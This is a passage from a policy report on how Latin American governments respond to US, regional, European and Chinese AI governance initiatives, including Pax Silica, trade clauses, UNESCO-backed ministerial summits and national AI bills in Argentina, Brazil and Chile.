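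American officials present these exports as a way for other countries to gain control over their own AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets out a plan to supply allies with "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" and contrasts "real AI sovereignty" with global governance. Kratsios, Helberg, and William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce, were in the delegation to the summit and promoted sales and diplomacy together.

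A government that buys a "sovereign" AI system could have a good deal of control over its data but very little over its supply. If it runs an American model in a data centre on its own territory, it may keep its data at home and adapt the system to its own language and laws, which are advantages over renting a service from abroad. However, the July 2025 order requires each package to comply with US export controls, so Washington can still restrict later deliveries of chips, updates or models.

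The order doesn't require buyers to endorse any AI principles. It also reserves no share of packages or finance for Latin America, and the companies choose their target markets. They will probably go first to countries with cheap power, a large government budget or many paying customers. Brazil could therefore attract them more than El Salvador, even though El Salvador is in Pax Silica and Brazil is not.

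### Digital clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements can restrict AI policy more tightly than statements of principle, because a party that breaks a trade agreement may face a formal dispute and lose trade benefits. These agreements seldom mention frontier safety, and affect AI policy mainly through rules on data, software and the treatment of foreign companies.

In November 2025 the White House published a framework for a trade agreement with Argentina, and similar ones with Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. Argentina committed to recognise the United States as an adequate jurisdiction for transfers of personal data. Under Argentine law, companies can send personal data more freely to countries with that status, so recognition would make it easier for AI services hosted in the United States to process Argentines' data. Argentina also agreed not to discriminate against American digital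 services or products.

The promise not to discriminate still allows an AI law. Argentina could, for instance, require every large developer to report accidents, regardless of where the developer is based. A law that applied only above a very high threshold of computing power would be easier to challenge as discriminatory, because nearly all the companies above it might be American. Whether such a law discriminates would depend on the final treaty's wording and on whoever settled the dispute.

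Mexico has had binding obligations since 2020, when its trade agreement with the United States and Canada took effect. The agreement's digital chapter bars governments from demanding a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software in their markets. A regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Mexico could therefore examine a system after an accident, but might have trouble demanding the code of every AI product before sale. The clause predates today's large models, and it is unclear whether it covers model weights. Testers can learn a great deal about a model from its responses, without seeing any code.

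Governments agreed to the 2025 frameworks while they were seeking relief from tariffs that Trump had imposed that year. They could refuse, but doing so would have hurt their chances of relief. The trade talks were therefore less voluntary than the OAS project or the standards workshops, which a government could skip with no obvious penalty.

### Latin American signatures on the Pax Silica texts

Reports from the June 2026 summit name different Latin American members. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported Helberg's announcement that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama would sign that week. EFE's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) named Argentina, Costa Rica and El Salvador as examples of new members, while The National named only Argentina and Costa Rica. These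 reports appeared while the summit was still under way and some of the governments had yet to sign.

The State Department's list, published on 26 June, includes all five. Ecoportal's *EE. UU. publica los primeros resultados de la cumbre Pax Silica 2026* (2026) reproduced the list's ten new names but described them as signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex described them as new members of Pax Silica, which is more likely to be right because it fits the count of 24 members.

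Paraguay joined later, on 23 October, when its foreign minister, Rubén Ramírez Lezcano, signed the declaration with Helberg in Washington, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). The State Department called Paraguay the 26th signatory.

The Latin American signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration are:

- Argentina (June 2026)
- Chile (June 2026)
- Costa Rica (June 2026)
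- El Salvador (June 2026)
- Panama (June 2026)
- Paraguay (October 2026)

The list for the AI Opportunity Statement is less certain. Ecoportal names these Latin American signatories:

- Argentina
- Chile
- Costa Rica
- El Salvador
- Panama

Ecoportal may have taken the five names from the wrong list, though governments that had just joined Pax Silica would have had little reason to refuse the milder statement that accompanied it. Other Latin American governments may be among the 35, because the statement was open to countries outside Pax Silica. Paraguay signed the declaration in October, but that does not establish that it supports the statement.

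Brazil and Mexico, the region's two largest economies, are not members of Pax Silica. Neither are Colombia and Peru, although both endorsed the OECD principles in 2019. The United States has brought in El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay, which were not among the early Latin American adherents to those principles, but it has not brought in the region as a whole.

#### What members offer and receive

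American officials want Latin American members mostly for their resources and for trade routes such as the Panama Canal. Argentina joined as a supplier of critical minerals and energy, according to Inversor Latam's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica* (2026). Paraguay, which has large hydroelectric dams, agreed with the United States to explore using Paraguayan power and minerals for what the State Department called "super intelligence infrastructure in the Americas".

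Paraguay's president, Santiago Peña, wants his country to produce technology as well as consume it, according to La Nación's *Paraguay busca ganar protagonismo tecnológico tras su ingreso a Pax Silica* (2026). He hopes that clean energy will attract investment and jobs. But as IANS noted, the State Department named no mining project, data centre or American company, and disclosed no finance or construction schedule. It also did not say whether large computing projects there would be commercially feasible.

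The most concrete obligation on Latin American members may come from the word "trusted" in the AI Opportunity Statement. Pax Silica signatories say in the statement they will explore exporting an AI stack that includes "trusted connectivity". American officials generally use "trusted" for networks without equipment from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The statement does not require anyone to remove such equipment, but American diplomats could cite it when a signatory next buys a mobile network or a data centre.

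At the summit, the State Department and Stanford University also announced a training program called Foundry School, which would start with seminars at Stanford for founders and chief executives of advanced manufacturing companies. They also plan a curriculum that allied countries can use in their education systems, Ecoportal reported. The curriculum is probably more useful to Latin America than the seminars, since few companies there do advanced manufacturing.

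### The cargo project in Panama

Panama is the only Latin American member for which the U.S. Department of State has designed a project in detail. The department's August notice, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), sets out the plan and invites bids of up to about $50 million for a cargo-checking system, which the department calls a "Silicon Highway".

Importers and carriers would submit customs data to the system, and an AI model would look for anomalies and give each shipment a risk score. A second tool would then analyse x-rays and photographs to check that the goods match their description. Companies that passed these checks could join a register of trusted shippers, whose cargo would move through a customs "Fast Lane". Finally, a cryptographically signed log would record who held the goods between the freight facility and the destination port. If it works,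 the system could make restricted chips harder to smuggle and speed up legitimate chip imports.

Panama's customs service would receive training and a new tool, but the US government would keep much of the control. Only American companies, non-profits and universities could apply for the award. The State Department must approve all foreign participants and sub-awardees, reviews each stage before the next begins, and retains rights to use the intangible property the project creates. The department expects the pilot to last about two years and then continue without US government money, so Panama might have to pay for the upkeep itself or find another funder.

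American officials are open about their own interests. In the notice, they describe the system as an alternative to the logistics platform of "strategic competitors", almost certainly meaning China. They also say that Pax Silica partnerships will bring large deals to American companies and create jobs in the United States. The project advances the order on AI exports, among other policies.

The department plans to extend the system to other countries in a second phase. Its list of priority countries includes Costa Rica, but not Argentina, Chile or El Salvador. Pax Silica membership did not guarantee a place on the list, which also includes Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam, none of which were members at the time of the June summit.

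Bureaucracy Times asked who would be able to see the project's commercial data, how a company could correct a mistake, and how customs officers should treat firms that the system does not rate as trusted. Panama's customs service would still make the legal decisions under Panamanian law. But a busy officer may tend to follow the risk score, so an error in the model could delay a company's goods even though no official had decided to stop them.

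The funding is also uncertain, because the notice makes it subject to availability. Bureaucracy Times noted that the US Senate's spending committee has called for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica, but in explanatory material that is not law.

### The draft letter on China's framework

The Pax Silica texts do not bar members from joining Chinese initiatives, but some American officials wanted to discourage them from doing so. On 14 August 2026, Reuters disclosed a draft State Department letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter warned them against also joining the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Chinese framework that Xi Jinping had announced in July.

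The letter does not name China but refers to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The officials who drafted the letter described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An unnamed US official told Reuters more directly that countries "can't have it both ways".

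Kazakhstan had prompted the warning by joining both groups. No other country was known to have done so, including the five Latin American members at that time. The draft would still have affected those five by ruling out joining both groups, an option the declaration leaves open.

The choice of addressees is odd because at least ten of the 35 governments had not joined Pax Silica and had signed only a page about innovation and investment. These governments could fairly reply that they had never made the commitment the letter describes. The drafters may have meant to invite them to join fully as well as to warn them.

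The State Department may never have sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The letter was still unsent on 17 August, according to *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026). The department may since have sent, rewritten or dropped it. The draft is reasonable evidence of what some officials wanted, but weak evidence of settled US policy.

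An unsent letter can still influence governments that have read about it. Reuters reported no sanction in the letter, and a country that ignored it would break no law. But Washington decides which partners get investment, pilot projects and export licences, so it can reward loyalty without announcing a penalty. Paraguay signed ten weeks after the disclosure, when its government could have known that the United States might expect exclusivity.

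The United States has some reason to worry about a Pax Silica partner that also works closely with the main target of American export controls, since members may share sensitive information about supply chains and coordinate those controls. That worry is stronger for a country that handles advanced chips than for one that signed a general statement about entrepreneurship. The China analyst Rui Ma argued, in a comment reported by The Next Web, that the letter might hurt Washington more than it helped, because countries would see one side using supply chains as a weapon and the other promoting open technology.

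### Access to American models

The US export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect on 12 June 2026. The models returned on 1 July, so foreign users were without them for 18 full days.

The Pax Silica summit took place in the middle of this period. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the grouping, whose members promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. At the time, citizens of those five countries could not use two of the leading AI products. People in Britain and Japan could not use them either, although both countries were closer US allies and had been members from the start.

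The order did not breach the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding document in which signatories promise only to make an effort. US officials could also argue that a short interruption was justified if it gave them time to deal with a serious security risk. But foreign governments had no say in whether the risk was serious enough, and the declaration gave them no right to notice or compensation.

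A short withdrawal matters little to someone who uses a model to draft emails, but it would be much more serious for a tax office whose fraud checks depend on one, because a replacement may give different answers and staff would have to test it before relying on it. Public bodies can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier ready and making sure they can move their data and software. This costs money, and small agencies may be tempted to skip it.

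Open-weight models offer some protection, since a government that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own machines. But many of the strongest are Chinese, and a government cannot count on getting the next version from China either. The Next Web noted that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to its leading models.

### Invitations since the summer

Apart from Paraguay's accession, the autumn brought few new openings for Latin America. None of the ten signatories that Combs listed for the San Francisco Declaration in November was from the region. They signed at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The name suggests that Washington had invited an inner group, so the absence of the region's six members doesn't by itself mean that any of them refused.

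This leaves Latin American members with an uncertain status. They belong to Pax Silica, but the San Francisco signatories have begun to define sensitive technology and critical infrastructure without them. The infrastructure to be protected includes ports and energy networks, which are largely why Panama and Paraguay joined. If the new working groups write common rules for this infrastructure, the two countries may receive a finished text to endorse, as many of their neighbours did with earlier AI principles.

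The two allied safety texts are still open to new endorsements. Neither calls for governments to stay out of Pax Silica, so the six members could sign without leaving it. Costa Rica would be a natural candidate because its technology minister supports independent testing.

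## What have Latin American governments agreed among themselves and with other partners?

Latin American governments have been negotiating their own texts on AI since 2023, mostly at ministerial summits supported by UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF. In these texts, they put human rights, inclusion and technical capacity first and devote very little space to frontier models. Their agreements with European partners have much the same priorities. Caribbean governments also take part in the summits, so the regional figures for the summits include them.

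### Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo

Ministers and senior officials first met on AI ethics in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) they took UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as the reference for their own policies. They warned that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global technology governance. They also objected to a division of labour in which the region supplies only raw data and low-paid manual labelling for other people's models.

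The ministers in Santiago agreed only to start analysing whether they needed new laws on AI. The analysis was to balance innovation against the control of risks through "ex ante" regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs. This starting point differed from that of American officials, who three years later recommended to the G20 that governments rely on existing law wherever possible.

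The most ambitious proposal in Santiago was an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The ministers set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare it. A year later they kept the working group, but their new declaration did not mention the council.

Colombia hosted a separate meeting in Cartagena in August 2024, partly to prepare a regional contribution to the UN's Global Digital Compact. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), seventeen governments promised to exchange knowledge on computing, education and public-sector AI, and to seek common positions in international forums. They wanted any international framework for AI to account for the region's gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. Cuba entered a reservation to a paragraph thanking the OAS and other international organisations, because some of them do not represent every country in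 the region. The OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026) treats the text as part of the UNESCO-aligned process, though the meeting was not a formal UNESCO summit.

At the second formal summit, in Montevideo in October 2024, the ministers decided to meet every year, passed leadership of the working group to Uruguay, and approved a roadmap with five priority areas (*Declaration of Montevideo*, 2024). The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) lists eleven products, most due within twelve months. They include a map of the region's AI rules, a method for designing and supervising new ones, workshops for political leaders, a study of racism in police uses of AI, and a study of how much computing power the region needs.

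| Summit | Governments | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | The declaration names none | Working group to prepare a regional AI council |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Curaçao, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay | Exchange of knowledge and common positions abroad |
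| Montevideo, October 2024 | Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay | Roadmap for 2024–2025 and yearly summits |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | Roadmap for 2026–2027 and a permanent working group |

The Montevideo list comes from the OECD's *Declaración de Santiago* and may be incomplete. The meetings have still included countries that most AI texts leave out. Ecuador and Paraguay took part in both 2024 meetings, and Guatemala in one. Participation also varies. Argentina and Costa Rica were in Cartagena but are not on the Montevideo list, while Mexico and El Salvador are on the Montevideo list only.

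Besides providing the reference text, UNESCO acts with CAF as the working group's technical secretariat and helps pay for the roadmap. It also offers governments a readiness assessment, a standard review of whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to apply the Recommendation. At least fourteen governments in the region have completed one, according to Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a joint position by thirty civil-society and academic organisations. Eight of them, including Paraguay, Peru and Cuba, published their reports after April 2025. Governments are not obliged to fix the problems an assessment finds, but completing one takes more work than signing a text, and these assessments are the best evidence that the series has had some effect inside national administrations.

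### The Santo Domingo Declaration

The summits soon stopped being yearly. Dominican Today announced the third summit for 2 and 3 October 2025 in *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025), but ministers did not meet until 25 and 26 June 2026, more than twenty months after the Montevideo summit.

SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries had agreed to the resulting Santo Domingo Declaration. Ministers described the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation and gave themselves twelve months to carry it out. Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries approved a separate, similarly named document, the Ministerial Declaration of Santo Domingo, at another meeting that autumn.

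The roadmap for 2026–2027 keeps the five areas of the first one almost unchanged:

- how governments oversee and regulate AI
- skills and changes in employment
- safeguards for vulnerable people
- the environment and the climate
- infrastructure, such as computing capacity and data

The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists the planned outputs. Governments will promote an open online course on taking gender into account in AI policy and a regional standard for data infrastructure. They will also promote studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes, where organisations can try out uses of data under supervision. The planned outputs also include a regional group of disinformation specialists and a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents.

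The group will bring together technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work for Latin America, told SciDev.Net that frequent elections and heavy use of social networks leave the region increasingly exposed. However, Luciana Benotti, a language-model researcher at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, pointed out that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false statements in a generative model's output. Even without a perfect detector, shared procedures could help an electoral authority decide whom to call and what to publish when a fake recording of a candidate appears.

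In Santo Domingo, the working group on AI ethics became a permanent body responsible for monitoring the roadmap and updating its outputs. The Dominican Republic will chair it for 2026 and 2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The ministers credited the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments, but the OECD did not report how many of the roadmap's eleven products the governments had finished. Burbano proposed measuring success by how many countries turn the commitments into public policy, a stricter measure than the production of documents.

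Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor in Uruguay, welcomed the work on disinformation but noticed that the agreement did not include the word "sovereignty", by which he means the ability to draw on knowledge produced by and for the region. This was a change from Montevideo, where the ministers had described their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty". Neither the OECD nor SciDev.Net explained the omission. More than 20 governments took part, so one or two objections may have been enough to keep the word out.

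### Two summits in one week

The Pax Silica summit in Washington, where 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, coincided with the one in Santo Domingo. The texts from both summits begin with regulation, but their aims for it are nearly opposite. The Washington signatories wanted regulation to favour growth and leave companies free to test and sell, while the ministers in Santo Domingo wanted their governments to be able to write and supervise rules in line with human rights law.

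Infrastructure comes last in the Santo Domingo roadmap, where it consists mostly of studies, workshops and a data standard. The Washington signatories wanted private investment in data centres and computing. The Washington text therefore offers more to a government that needs a data centre soon, although neither text includes money to build one. Only the Santo Domingo text mentions people whom an automated system has treated unfairly and workers who may lose their jobs to AI.

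A government could reasonably support both. All five Latin American governments that joined Pax Silica that week had taken part in at least one of the 2024 regional meetings, and the Santo Domingo roadmap does not prevent countries from courting investors. A conflict would arise later if a government used the regional method to design a strict AI law and American officials objected.

### Europe and converging rules

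European governments have sought closer regulatory ties with the region than the United States has. The EU and its Latin American and Caribbean partners launched their Digital Alliance in Bogotá in March 2023, according to the European Commission. The alliance aims to extend a transatlantic data cable, build centres for earth-observation data, support start-ups, and bring digital rules closer together.

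In November 2023, twelve governments signed a statement on AI rules in Madrid. Seven were from Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay) and five from the EU (Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Slovenia and Spain), according to *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023), published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office. They committed to share regulatory measures, hold a regular dialogue and bring their AI policies and legal frameworks closer together ahead of the EU's 2025 summit with the region in Colombia. They also promised to encourage AI in Spanish, Portuguese and other official EU languages, and to set up test environments for start-ups.

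European negotiators had not yet finished the AI Act, so the Latin American signatories who promised "convergence" could not know exactly which rules they might be converging on. Most EU members did not sign, and neither did Brazil, Latin America's largest market. Spain, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, had an interest in showing that other countries would follow the European model.

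The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2024) collected proposals on regulatory sandboxes and high-performance computing from meetings in Cartagena, Montevideo and Santiago. The partners held another high-level session in 2025 (EEAS, *EU-LAC Digital Alliance*, 2025). European officials describe the shared approach as "human-centric", meaning that it protects fundamental rights and manages the risks of particular applications. This is close to the language of Santiago and Montevideo, and vague enough to cover both countries with a detailed AI law and countries with none.

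The summit that the 2023 signatories had expected took place in Santa Marta on 9 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Joint Declaration of the CELAC-EU Summit 2025* (2025). By then the United States was also seeking partners in the region, and days later it reached a trade framework with Argentina that included digital commitments.

### The Ibero-American AI Alliance

Spain hosted the region again on 3 November 2026, when ministers from the Ibero-American community (19 Latin American countries plus Spain, Portugal and Andorra) met in Madrid and agreed to create an Ibero-American AI Alliance. According to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026), 20 of the 22 countries launched it, with voluntary contributions of up to €500,000 a year, while Argentina and Paraguay stayed out.

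The alliance is the most practical of the region's AI agreements. Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes three lines of work:

- Data: a federated data space, in which each country keeps its own data and decides what to share and on what terms.
- Models: a shared technical base that countries can adapt to their own languages and needs. It would build on existing projects such as Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA and LATAM GPT, which Chile leads.
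- Computing: a way to match researchers and public bodies that need computing power with countries that have some to spare, without building new regional infrastructure.

Membership is voluntary, and a country that joins must make a public contribution in money or in kind, so the twenty governments that launched the alliance may not all have committed resources to it. Even if the €500,000 ceiling applies to each country and all twenty pay the maximum, the total would be €10 million a year. That could pay for good collections of text in Guaraní or Quechua and for adapting open models, but it is far too little to train a frontier model, so the region's governments would still depend on foreign developers for the most capable systems.

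Ministers also approved a Madrid Declaration with thirteen priorities, including ethical AI, secure data exchange, technological sovereignty and linguistic diversity, as El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported. They said that respect for rights complements innovation because it creates trust. Venezuela also signed, according to CiudadCCS's *Venezuela suscribe en Madrid la Declaración Iberoamericana de IA*. Sovereignty, which Lecumberry had found missing in Santo Domingo, was again central to a regional text within five months.

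Two days later, the heads of state and government took up the alliance at their own summit, which fewer than ten Latin American leaders attended. Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) reported that Argentina and Paraguay formally dissociated themselves from the AI agreement. Andrés Allamand, the Ibero-American secretary-general, called such reservations "absolutely normal" and said the core of the final declaration had consensus.

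Both dissenters belong to Pax Silica, which Paraguay had joined less than two weeks earlier. Washington's partners do not appear to have had to choose between Pax Silica and the summit's AI alliance, since Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama are also Pax Silica members and did not dissociate themselves from the AI alliance. Argentina also rejected the summit's charters on academic mobility and care work, which suggests a wider dislike of such agreements. That explanation fits Paraguay less well, since it rejected only the AI agreement and had taken part in both regional AI meetings in 2024.

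### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Caribbean governments became more involved in the frontier-safety debate on 23 November 2026, when a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She may have meant the Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched in September.

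According to Xinhua, the Bridgetown text urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks in poorer countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used the occasion to ask for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that each country would not have to discover the same dangers alone.

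Mottley's account combines a demand for control of the most capable models with a demand for a fairer share of the means to build and test AI. Other texts mostly keep these demands separate. But the account is weak evidence of Latin American opinion, because Xinhua names no participating government except Barbados, and a call issued in a summit's name does not show which governments would sign it.

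### China's offer: WAICO

China offers the region another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai, where China also hoped to place its headquarters, and Xi Jinping announced its framework a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way for developing countries to gain access to AI technology and training and to take part in making the rules. This addresses the complaint that ministers made in Santiago about their absence from global governance. It is far from certain, however, that members will have real influence over an organisation that China proposed and hosts.

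None of the five Latin American countries then in Pax Silica was known to have joined WAICO by mid-August 2026. Paraguay, the sixth Latin American member, has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing and is very unlikely to join WAICO. The August reports covered overlap between the two groups, so they do not show whether countries outside Pax Silica, such as Brazil, Mexico, Cuba and Venezuela, had joined WAICO.

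A government can already download Chinese open-weight models, so it does not need to join WAICO to get Chinese technology. Membership would matter mainly for training, finance and political recognition.

### Where frontier risk fits in

None of the eleven products in the 2024 roadmap and none of the outputs the OECD listed for 2026–2027 involve testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The regional texts mention advanced models mostly as something the region lacks. In Cartagena, governments promised to share good practice on building "general-purpose and advanced" models in Spanish and Portuguese. The 2024 roadmap discusses large language models mainly in terms of the electricity they consume and the computing power the region would need to use them well. Ministers in Santiago endorsed safety and human oversight as general principles, but they did not discuss how a government might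 lose control of a model or what it should do then.

The case for these priorities starts with harms that people in the region already face. Burbano argues that organisations adopt AI faster than the region's institutions can regulate it, which exposes women, indigenous and Afro-Caribbean communities, informal workers and children to biased systems and lost jobs. The Globethics position adds poorly paid data labelling and data centres that use scarce water. It also notes that the leading models learn mostly from English text and work unevenly in the region's languages. For a hospital in rural Peru, a model that misunderstands a Quechua speaker may be a greater risk than one that resists shutdown.

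Capacity comes next because oversight depends on it. According to the Latin American AI index that Globethics cites, the region receives about 1.12% of global AI investment. It also has too few specialists and little representation in the bodies that write technical standards. A government in this position could sign a pledge on independent evaluation but could not carry it out. Spending on computing and skilled staff would therefore eventually improve safety too. The same organisations ask for independent audits, bans on some uses of AI, and regional capacity to evaluate systems, so they do not see rights and safety as competing goals.

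This reasoning is partly sound, but it puts off frontier risk until the region has more capacity. A cyberattack by an AI agent could hit a Latin American hospital or power grid long before then, and the country would have had no say in how the model was tested. Endorsing the Call or the Paris Declaration would be one way to join the debate over testing. As an easy first step, the working group could also widen its disinformation playbook to cover other serious AI incidents, since in both cases officials in different countries need to know whom to warn and how quickly.

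## Why do Latin American governments answer differently?

By late 2026 Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador belonged to Pax Silica, while Brazil, Mexico and Peru did not. The seven governments differ in how close they are to Washington, how much their economies depend on the United States, and what AI rules they have or are writing. Political closeness explains their choices best, but it fits some cases badly and does little to predict the laws their legislatures will pass.

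### Argentina

Argentina has no general AI law. The Latin American and Caribbean group in the Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that the science committee of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies held round tables on regulation with business people, researchers and officials in the second half of 2024 (GRULAC-UIP, 2025). President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, opposes new rules and has promoted Argentina to technology companies as a lightly regulated place to build. A 2024 investment law gives large projects, including those in technology, stable tax and currency terms for 30 years.

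Argentina's government under Milei has supported Washington's AI policy more consistently than the government of any other large economy in the region. It joined Pax Silica, accepted digital clauses in a trade framework and stayed out of the Ibero-American AI Alliance. According to the US commerce secretary, it also endorsed the Carolina Principles.

Trade alone would not predict Argentina's answer, because the country trades more with Brazil and China than with the United States. Its financial dependence on Washington is greater. In October 2025, the US Treasury provided a $20 billion currency swap line to support the peso shortly before Argentina's midterm elections. President Milei has also kept an older swap line with China's central bank, although he said as a candidate that he would not do business with communists.

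Argentina has little capacity to supervise AI. Its data protection agency enforces a law from 2000, and the country has no public institute that tests frontier models. A government that wants few AI rules has little reason to create such an institute, so Argentina will probably rely on American companies and officials to judge whether a model is safe.

### Brazil

Brazil's Senate approved bill 2338/2023, a general AI law, on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments. The law would sort AI systems into risk levels according to their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, and each level would carry its own duties (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, 2023). A special committee there held twelve public hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

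The bill then stalled. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said deputies were still writing their version and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The Senate would have to vote on any changes, so agreeing on them beforehand could prevent a second long delay. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. The bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still promoting it during the campaign in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a vote.

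Copyright is one of the open disputes. At a debate in August, specialists and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and authors' rights without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

Brazilian institutions have meanwhile acted on narrower problems. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that a Chamber committee approved a separate bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination. The electoral court also set strict rules for AI use in the 2026 campaign. American officials could cite the court as an existing authority that dealt with AI without waiting for a general law.

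The Brazilian government has taken differing international positions on AI governance. In July 2025 Brazil hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, whose leaders called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. Fourteen months later Brazil was among the G20 members that, according to Washington, unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, though there is no published record of a vote. Brazil gave up little by agreeing, because the principles allow a risk-based law.

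China buys more than a quarter of Brazil's exports and the United States about an eighth. In July 2025 Trump added a 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and partly over Brazilian court orders to American social media companies. This recent trade pressure over a digital dispute could make Brazilian officials either more careful about the AI bill or more determined to pass it.

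Brazil has more regulators to build on than most of its neighbours. The executive has sent Congress a companion bill that would create SIA, a national system to coordinate AI regulation and governance. A column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the combined framework might create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promised if deputies left the text unchanged. Passing both bills would not by itself give regulators the people they need to test the most capable models.

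### Chile

Chile's Senate now has two very different versions of an AI law before it. The government of left-wing president Gabriel Boric introduced the first on 7 May 2024. In the message accompanying the bill, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2024) said that Chile was the first country to carry out UNESCO's readiness assessment, with more than 300 participants, and that the results had shown a need for new regulation. Slides published by CCS (2025), Santiago's chamber of commerce, list human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination among the bill's guiding principles.

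The bill described in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) has four levels of risk, like the EU's AI Act, ranging from unacceptable to no evident risk. It bans uses such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour, and puts stricter duties on AI used in education, employment, health and public order. A supervisory body would audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or about $1.4 million. That could hurt a Chilean start-up but would have little effect on a company that spends billions on data centres.

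The right-wing president José Antonio Kast took office in March 2026, and his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, set out to replace the bill. She called it "incongruent" and criticised its European emphasis on preventing risks and banning uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government looked instead to the United States and Singapore. Experts warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy while still protecting people's rights, Corvalán reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026).

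In September Lincolao and a group of legislators took the debate to Washington, where their programme included the White House. The delegation wanted to learn about other countries' standards and governance, according to Corvalán's *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (2026). The visit gave American officials a chance to influence the text, but the government had already announced its change of direction.

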